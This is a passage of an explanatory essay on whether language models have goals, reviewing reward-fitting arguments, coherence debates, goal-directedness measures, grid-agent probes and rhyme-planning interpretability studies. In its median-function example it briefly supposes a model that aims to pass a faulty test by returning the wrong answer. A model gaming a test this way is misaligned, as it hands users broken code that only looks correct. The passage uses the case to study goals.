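As Rafailov and colleagues proved, any language model is optimal for some reward if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, so finding such a reward is no evidence that the model has a goal. This triviality argument doesn't depend on the bonus. Suppose a model always gives the same completion, ŷ(x), to a prompt x. Define the reward as:

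R(x, y) = 1 if y = ŷ(x), and 0 otherwise

No policy can do better than this model, whether it writes a correct median function or the word "banana" four hundred times. The construction is especially easy in the prefix tree because only one route leads to each completion. On the grid, going up then right ends on the same square as going right then up, so a reward that depends only on the final square can't single out the first route. The reward would have to depend on the individual moves.

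Real models usually choose their tokens at random, and a similar construction works for them. Let p be any distribution that gives positive probability to the same completions as the reference model, and let:

R(y) = β log(p(y)/p_ref(y))

This is the earlier formula for the penalised optimum, solved for the reward and without its constant term, so the optimum is p itself.

For example, one version of the toy model generates its seven possible completions equally often. With the original toy model as the reference and β = 0.5, this version is optimal for a reward that gives 0.43 to b and −0.28 to aa. The completion b gets the highest reward only because the reference model generates it least often. If the reference model also generated all seven equally often, this version would be optimal for a reward of 0 for every completion. The fitted reward therefore depends on the choice of reference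 model as well as on the model itself.

### Money pumps

A similar dispute arose over whether highly capable AI systems must behave as if they were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The argument for this view starts with agents that have circular preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends where it started, $150 poorer, in what philosophers call a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that strong enough optimisation should eliminate losses that people can easily foresee, so a highly capable agent should look coherent to us.

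Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected with a version of the triviality argument. As Ronny Fernandez summarises it in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

Ngo largely agrees, and distinguishes two kinds of outcome that a utility function could rank. If the outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip, and no behaviour is incoherent. If they are states of the world at one moment, the round trip looks incoherent, provided the traveller could have stayed put. But the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Ngo later doubted that these two definitions were useful, but still held to the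 broad argument.

A money pump needs a return to an earlier state, which never happens in the prefix tree. Suppose a user repeatedly asks a model to improve a sentence, and the model changes "big" to "large", "large" to "huge" and "huge" back to "big". The user has paid for three revisions and has the original sentence again. But the prefix now contains all three revisions, so it is a new state, and a utility function over prefixes can rank it above every earlier one.

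The revisions form a loop if we treat the latest draft as the state. This merges prefixes that have the same latest draft, and as with the groups of prefixes discussed earlier, the right way to merge them depends on the purpose. Calling the revisions wasteful assumes that the goal concerns the wording and the resources used, but not the conversation. Since this already assumes a goal, we can't use the loop to prove that there is one.

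A definition of goals that leaves out histories misses goals that depend on what happens along the way. Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The evidence of success may not all exist at any single moment. A programmer who asks an agent to move a database without taking the website offline has a similar goal, because the final files don't show whether the website stayed up.

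In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that the arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training can exert such a pressure. If a scorer judged only the final sentence and deducted a little for every revision, reinforcement learning would tend to remove the circle of revisions. But that pressure would come from the designer's choice of what to score, which the coherence theorems don't supply.

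### Goals that a reward can't express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. This doesn't follow from the fact that every policy fits some reward.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and start from four standard axioms of rational choice. The preference must cover every pair of distributions. It must be transitive, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. It must not jump suddenly as probabilities change. It must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same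 proportions, never changes which is preferred.

Under these axioms, there is a utility u for every history. Each step t after a history h can then earn the change in utility it causes:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the starting point. Bowling and colleagues warn that calculating them generally requires remembering the whole history. In the token-level MDP, the state is the whole history, so any assignment of scores to completions counts as a Markov reward.

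If the reward could depend only on the latest token, many scores would be impossible. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for such cases, which amounts to:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Each step adds a fixed amount and multiplies the utility of everything after it by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. In the toy example, giving a score of 1 to any completion that contains a b fits this rule if b adds 1 with a factor of 0, so that nothing after it counts, and a adds 0 with a factor of 1. Giving a score of 1 only to bb doesn't fit. The completion b scores 0, so r(b), the amount b adds, must be 0. The rule then gives bb a score of 0 + γ(b) × 0 = 0, where γ(b) is b's factor.

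Even with the prefix as the state, some goals can't be expressed by scoring each answer separately. Suppose a company wants its model to use British spelling in every answer or American spelling in every answer, and doesn't mind which. For two equally common prompts, let B₁ and B₂ be the scores of the British answers and A₁ and A₂ the scores of the American ones. The two consistent policies have a combined score of (B₁ + B₂) + (A₁ + A₂). The two inconsistent policies have a combined score of (B₁ + A₂) + (A₁ + B₂), which is the same. So no choice of scores can make both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones.

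Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two states and two actions in each. Any reward that makes three of the four policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. They find cases that no reward can express for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these counterexamples don't establish exactly which tasks a reward can express. For a single prompt, the prefix tree removes the problem with trajectories, since one can give better completions higher numbers. The spelling example shows that the problem with sets of policies remains.

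Some target distributions also cannot be expressed as a reward alone. Suppose a user wants a simulated coin that gives heads and tails equally often. The coin's expected reward is the average of the scores for heads and tails, so it can never exceed the score of a model that always gives the better-scoring answer. Preferring the fair coin to both a coin that always gives heads and one that always gives tails violates independence. The penalised objective can still have the fair coin as its optimum, because the penalty depends on the model's probabilities as well as on the text it writes.

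### What gives a goal claim content

A claim that a model has a goal is informative only if it rules out some things the model might have done. It also helps if the goal can be described briefly. A reward function that rewards only the model's actual output has to contain that output, which could take about 4,700 bits for a 300-token completion from a vocabulary of 50,000, and it would need another entry for every new prompt. In contrast, "It writes programs that pass the tests" is one sentence and covers prompts that nobody has tried yet. Fernandez develops this point in a reply to Shah, asking whether maximising a utility function is the best or simplest explanation of the behaviour.

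Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals through behaviour for a related reason. If a goal is simply a certain policy, an agent can achieve it only by carrying out that policy, which leaves little role for intelligence. They define goals without reference to the environment, so that working out how to achieve them is a separate task.

The aim should also stay the same across prompts. Suppose one of the company's tests wrongly expects the median of 1, 2 and 3 to be 3. A model that aims to pass tests would write a function that returns 3 for that list, while a model that aims to write correct programs would write one that returns 2, and might report the mistake. Both descriptions fit the first request equally well, but they lead to different predictions here.

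A short description and consistency across prompts aren't enough, because a program that prints "banana" whatever the prompt has both. The program doesn't change its means when circumstances change. If someone put a wall above the robot's starting square, a robot with a fixed rule of going up first would push against the wall forever, while a robot working towards the corner would go right first. Changing means in this way seems to be the most important of the three conditions, because it separates an outcome that a system works towards from one that it merely produces.

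Text generation presents fewer obstacles than a grid with walls. Within a single completion, nothing can stop a chosen token from being added to the text. Changed circumstances have to come from the prompt, a tool that returns an error, or a person who edits the unfinished text. For example, a coding agent that finds a software library missing and writes the function itself has changed its means in the ordinary sense.

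### Is next-token prediction a goal?

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argues that large language models have no goals. He uses computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and says that a system without goals merely behaves. When Patel suggested that the models' goal was next-token prediction, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world," adding that a model that predicts incoming tokens doesn't influence them.

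This is right about pretraining, where the next token comes from a document. During generation, the model's own tokens become part of its input, but that makes it easier to see that successfully predicting what comes next isn't the model's goal. If it were, the model could write text that is easy to predict.

A token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The toy's average surprise at the first token of its own text is 1.03, and it would be 0 if the toy always stopped immediately. Pretraining doesn't produce this behavior, because it scores the model on the collection of 100 texts, and a model that always stopped immediately would give 80 of them a probability of 0. So next-token prediction describes a target distribution, the one that matches the collection, rather than an outcome that the model brings about.

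Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. Whether this description fits pretraining depends on what counts as the action. If the action is a single guess and the reward is 1 for a correct one, the toy should always guess *a* first, which is right 50% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the true probabilities is right only 38% of the time. For training to produce the true probabilities, the action must be the whole list of probabilities and the reward must be the logarithm of the probability given to the actual token. Pretraining then fits the description, but each episode ends before the action can affect anything, so Sutton's objection still stands.

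Patel's stronger reply is that current models also undergo a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Patel gave the example of a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton largely conceded the point for mathematics, saying that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". Sutton thinks mathematics is different because it involves planning with rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. Sutton's denial therefore applies most clearly to pretraining and to ordinary conversation, where Sutton sees no feedback about what the model should have said.

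Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* calls the claim that language models have no goals absurd. It accuses Sutton of essentialism, meaning that he declares they can never do something because they lack some feature, even when people point to them doing it. A commenter on the post observed, perhaps more usefully, that McCarthy's definition of intelligence doesn't require the goals to be the system's own, since an intelligent servant could pursue someone else's. A model that reliably writes what users ask for would meet this definition because of the aims in their prompts, but that wouldn't settle whether the network has aims of its own.

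Sutton's emphasis has since changed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton still calls having a goal a central part of the mind, but the main complaint about language models is that their weights never change while people use them. This is a criticism of how they learn. Fixed weights don't rule out working towards a goal, since a chess program with fixed parameters still adapts its moves to its opponent.

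### What training selects for and what the model pursues

Even if next-token prediction were a goal of the training process, the trained network might not have that goal. Scott Alexander argues this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, which is a closer match for next-token prediction.

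Alexander also cites Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The network has to track how many characters it has used on the current line. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line using a kind of rotation. Although the task is pure next-token prediction, the researchers found that the network counts characters to do it.

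The evolutionary comparison shows that a trained system need not aim at its training objective, but it leaves open whether some systems do. The line-break result is also weak evidence either way, because a system that did aim to predict well would still need some way to count characters.

The same gap exists after reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, which belong to the agent, from objective goals, which belong to its designer. The company's reward for passing three tests is an objective goal. Training on it could produce a model that works to pass tests, one that works to write correct programs, or one that has no goal and has just learned which kinds of code usually pass. All three could pass every test the company used. Their behavior would begin to differ when a test was wrong or when the usual kind of code stopped working.

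## What evidence would show that a model works towards a goal?

Researchers have tried two ways of distinguishing a model that works towards a goal from one that has only learned useful habits. Some check how well a goal predicts the model's choices, especially when circumstances change. Others look inside the network for a representation of the goal, then alter that representation to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

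### Predicting choices from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to the left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate goal assigns a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

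Knowing the goal doesn't tell us how good the mouse is at achieving it, so the measure allows for every level of competence. At each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves the same average utility, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies have the form:

π_k(a ∣ s) = exp(k E[U ∣ a, s]) / Σ exp(k E[U ∣ a′, s]), summed over all actions a′

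When k is 0 the choice is random, and as k grows the best action becomes more likely. This is the penalised optimum from earlier, with a reference model that picks actions at random and with β = 1/k. If there are n possible actions, the score is:

score = max over k of E[log π_k(a ∣ s)] − log(1/n)

For the mouse, the best fit is k = 0.69, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess would get log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because k can be negative and the cheese's location explains its moves just as well.

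MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent act at random more often. It also fell when they kept the agent's policy optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to several. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

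The score depends heavily on what the candidate goals are about. Suppose a model has to write two tokens, each of them a or b, and always writes ab. If the candidates include every utility function over the finished text, one of them rewards only ab and predicts the model's output perfectly. The score is then 2 × log 2 = 1.39, the maximum, and a model that always wrote ba would get the same score. If the only candidate goal is to write a text containing at least one b, the score drops to 0.29, because ba and bb meet that goal equally well and the best prediction gives ab a probability of one third.

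The score of 1.39 is a numerical version of the triviality argument. MacDermott and colleagues accept the argument, and say that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text wouldn't be very insightful. They propose measuring goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude the system's own actions. For the median function, these could be the test results or whether the salary report is right.

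Another of their theorems shows that if choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one, provided we allow any utility function over each. A model that only writes text affects the salary report only through that text. The prompt and completion together will therefore always score at least as high as the report, so the score can't show that the model is aiming at the report rather than the text.

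### Using the abilities a model has

A clumsy mouse scores lower than a skilful one on this measure, even if it is trying just as hard to reach the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

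A model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly, as long as it does as well as its abilities allow.

To estimate those abilities, they gave each model a large task and, separately, the smaller tasks that make it up. All the tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Whenever a model measures a block, the program adds a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The model can measure a block any number of times and average the results.

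| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build those two towers, although the program changes 20% of actions at random and often adds distracting text from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
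| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

Information Gathering compares each model with a simulated builder that stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The builder's estimates are as far off as the model's were when estimating a height was its only task. With four blocks, two random ones have a combined height of 15 centimetres on average and the tallest two reach 17. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 and the model averaged 16.2, they would beat a random choice by 1.8 and 1.2 centimetres, so the model's goal-directedness would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

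In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Most of the others fell short, especially on tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

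The goal-directedness score also differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they did no better than the other models when building was part of Plan and Execute, so they scored low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made it do worse.

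The consistent order suggests that the score measures something stable about each model, but that may not be how strongly the model is directed at a goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that they measured only how the models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any other goals the models might have. They also had to assume that small tasks demand less effort than large ones. They did not test reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

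### Errors that vary from run to run

The models' habit of measuring too little was systematic. Other mistakes disappear when the same model tries the same task again. A model that works steadily towards the wrong goal should make systematic mistakes, so the mix of the two kinds is indirect evidence about goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured it by splitting error into two parts:

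error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed in each run. Suppose the code passes a certain test in a share p of runs, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, which is the chance that the model's code would pass the test in another run after failing it in one.

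Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 samples per question. In all of these settings, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also less consistent when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same question, which suggests that the trend isn't only due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning. Answers with longer and shorter reasoning were about equally accurate in this comparison. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

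Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Part of this pattern may come from how error-incoherence is measured. When a model starts to solve a hard problem in some of its attempts, p and the error-incoherence both rise. On easy questions, a strong model's few remaining errors may be ones it makes every time.

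They also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is one of the few cases where the goal is known exactly. With larger transformers, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the kinds of error they measured, but varied outcomes don't rule out a steady goal. A beginner at darts may aim at the bullseye every time and still scatter darts across the board. Consistent errors don't establish a goal either, since a model may repeat a common misconception because it was in the training data. The researchers also note that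 their tasks had well-specified objectives. They expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

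Both mice score 0 on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. If no choice affects the utility, the most random policy that achieves that utility is to choose at random, which predicts the mouse's choices no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues had already said that their score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Putting the cheese back and watching the mouse again could provide that evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the approach of Everitt and colleagues might avoid these problems because it takes ability into account. But the formula of Everitt and colleagues gives 0/0 for the mouse with no cheese, which is undefined.

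Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Changing the kind of cheese or feeding the mouse first can rule out some descriptions, but one can always add another detail, so experiments never narrow the descriptions down to one. The cliff grid has the same problem. When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal several squares wide, the agent headed for the nearest squares, and its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those squares better than it fitted the reward they had used.

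For practical purposes, it may be enough to separate the descriptions that matter. The wrong test in the median example separates a model that aims to pass tests from one that aims to write correct programs. It leaves many finer distinctions unresolved, but a company deciding whether to trust the model's code could accept that.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same time, each taking the other's move into account. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, so the usual calculations no longer apply. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A conversation has no such loop because the user and the model take turns, but the model's best reply may still depend on how the user will respond to it. If the user's habits are stable, one can treat them as part of the environment, as in the POMDP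 for a coding agent. If the user is also trying to work out what the model will do, their decisions again depend on each other, as the mice's do.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Anyone who starts from Dennett's view should be able to accept most of this. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

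They also object to looking for goals inside a network, because different networks may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This problem is harder than the one most interpretability researchers work on, because they usually study a single network and compare its activations on different inputs.

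### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B controls an agent on a grid much like the robot's, but with walls. The prompt shows the whole map as text, with one token per cell. The model reasons, chooses a direction and then sees the updated map.

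The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model tried each one ten times. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. They were optimal 100% of the time on open floors and 66.6% in full mazes. These figures alone could reflect either how well the model can navigate or how steadily it works towards the goal.

To check whether the model depended on familiar layouts, the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and they made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A model with a fixed preference for moving, say, up and to the right would have done worse on many of the altered grids.

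Other grids contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch the key first. Another version had a key but no door.

| | Locked door | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Share of moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | not applicable | 75% |

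An agent that always collects keys out of habit would also succeed every time with the locked door, so the two versions are more informative together. When the key had no use, GPT-OSS-20B left it alone in 83% of runs. It therefore mostly changed its means to suit the circumstances, which seemed the most important feature for telling a goal from a habit.

The useless key still influenced the agent's moves. Fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal, so the 75% figure refers to a small number of moves, but those mistakes clearly tended to be towards the key. In a further version, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data,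 and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

### Reading the agent's map

An agent may go the wrong way because it isn't aiming for the goal, or because it is mistaken about where the goal is. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activations. The probes predicted whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The activations came from the last few tokens before the model began to reason and the last few after it finished.

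Before the model reasoned, the best probes identified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly. They found the general area of the agent and the goal but often marked neighbouring cells as well. On the largest grids, their top predictions were less than two squares off on average. A linear probe identified only 39% of cells correctly on 11 by 11 grids, so the map is not stored in a simple form. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the better probes fell from 75% to 60%.

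The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is suggestive, but some agreement would occur by chance. For instance, when the goal is up and to the right on an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better, with about 87% optimal there and 82.5% on the decoded map. The fit to the decoded map improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

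Another set of probes tried to predict the next ten moves together. The best of them got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. But the probes predicted the first five moves as a sequence better from activations before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Choosing among four directions at random would get 0.1%, though this is a low baseline because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. Arghal and colleagues interpret the results as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the grid and the route towards the immediate choice.

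A probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens of the map or at the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map didn't change the moves. So the study shows that the network contains information about the goal and mostly behaves appropriately for it, but it doesn't establish a causal link between the two.

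The goal in all these experiments is a square. A separate program keeps track of the agent's position, and the agent can reach the same square after very different texts. The study therefore merges an enormous number of prefixes into a few dozen or a few hundred positions before testing for goals. This is sensible for studying agents, but it can't show whether a model ever works towards a piece of text.

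### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is one place to look for this evidence, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and everything before it. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model's computation using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features had led to a given word. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

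Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons.

They confirmed this by changing the features. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did this at the line break. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line again. In 70% of cases, the line ended with that word, and the earlier words had changed to suit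 it. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to "green".

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a piece of text acting as a goal. The target is the whole set of lines that end in "rabbit", rather than a single completion, and these lines lie on many branches of the prefix tree. The network represents the target in advance, and changing that representation changes both the ending and the words leading up to it. A further test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of a line and see whether the model still reached "rabbit".

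The prefix determines this plan, as it does the KV cache, so the prefix is still a complete state. The plan is short-lived because it covers one line of fewer than ten words. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say this could be because their tools missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. They also describe their examples as success cases and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

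### Planning in open models

Several groups have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation that causes it both to produce a later word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). They argue that being able to predict the later word from the network's activations isn't enough, because one could do that for a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan.

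The first test was whether models choose an article to fit the word that follows it. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because "accountant" comes next. Among five Qwen3 models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, features for words like "accountant" were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activation by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had been wrong. The features had little effect when the right article was "a", which models tend to write anyway.

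Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line around it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had, so a model can rhyme well without planning backwards.

Other studies also found that size matters, but they differ on how large a model must be to plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a simpler method of changing activations and found evidence of planning, both for rhymes and for answers to questions, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes on three families of models. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had information about the coming rhyme clearly concentrated at the line break.

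Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the line-break experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features had an effect at only one position, nearly always just before the rhyming word, where the change could influence that word directly. The effect was large enough to change what the model would write in only two of seven combinations of model and feature set. When Jacopin added a new word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word appeared at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

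Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. The models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin had to look for features by the words they promote, which could miss features that represent a plan. The experiment that replaced all the activations doesn't depend on finding those features, so its result is fairly strong evidence that models of this size don't store a rhyme at the line break.

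Nobody knows how far the result for rhymes extends to other kinds of text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small open models for similar features and found none for types of code or for cooking. It attributes the success with rhymes to the large amount of poetry on the web, which gave the models separate features for groups of rhyming words. Models may also plan the programs they write, but in a form this method can't detect.

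## Does the goal belong to the network, the character or the whole system?

In the experiments with grids and rhymes, each model had one goal. A completion can also contain two goals that conflict. Suppose a user asks a model to write a negotiation over a second-hand bicycle, in which the seller won't accept less than $200 and the buyer won't pay more than $300. The model writes both sides. The seller mentions the new tyres and asks for $290, the buyer points to the rust and offers $210, and they settle on $250.

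If the price is p, the seller gains p − 200 and the buyer gains 300 − p. These gains add up to 100 at any price between 200 and 300, so a writer who cared equally about both wouldn't mind which price they reached. Yet the seller's lines push the price up and the buyer's lines push it down. Assuming a goal of a high price therefore predicts the seller's lines well and the buyer's badly, although the same network produced both.

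When people say that "the model" wants a high price, they could mean any of four things.

| Possible bearer of the goal | In this example |
|---|---|
| The network | The fixed parameters that give the next-token probabilities for both characters' lines |
| The sampling loop | The program that draws each token and appends it |
| The character | The seller |
| The product | The network and the loop, together with a company's instructions, tools and filters |

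The sampling loop is the least likely of these to have the goal. It can make behaviour more consistent. If the seller's answer to an offer depends on one token, which is "no" with probability 0.6, a loop that always picks the most likely token makes the seller refuse every time. But it would make the buyer more consistent in the same way, so it doesn't favour high prices over low ones.

A product can add a goal that the network lacks. Suppose a company uses the model to sell bicycles, and the network writes a firm reply to a low offer 30% of the time. If a program generates ten replies and sends the firmest, the buyer will receive a firm reply about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The parameters and the description of the seller have not changed, so the extra pressure towards high prices comes from the program that chooses among the replies.

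### The simulator view

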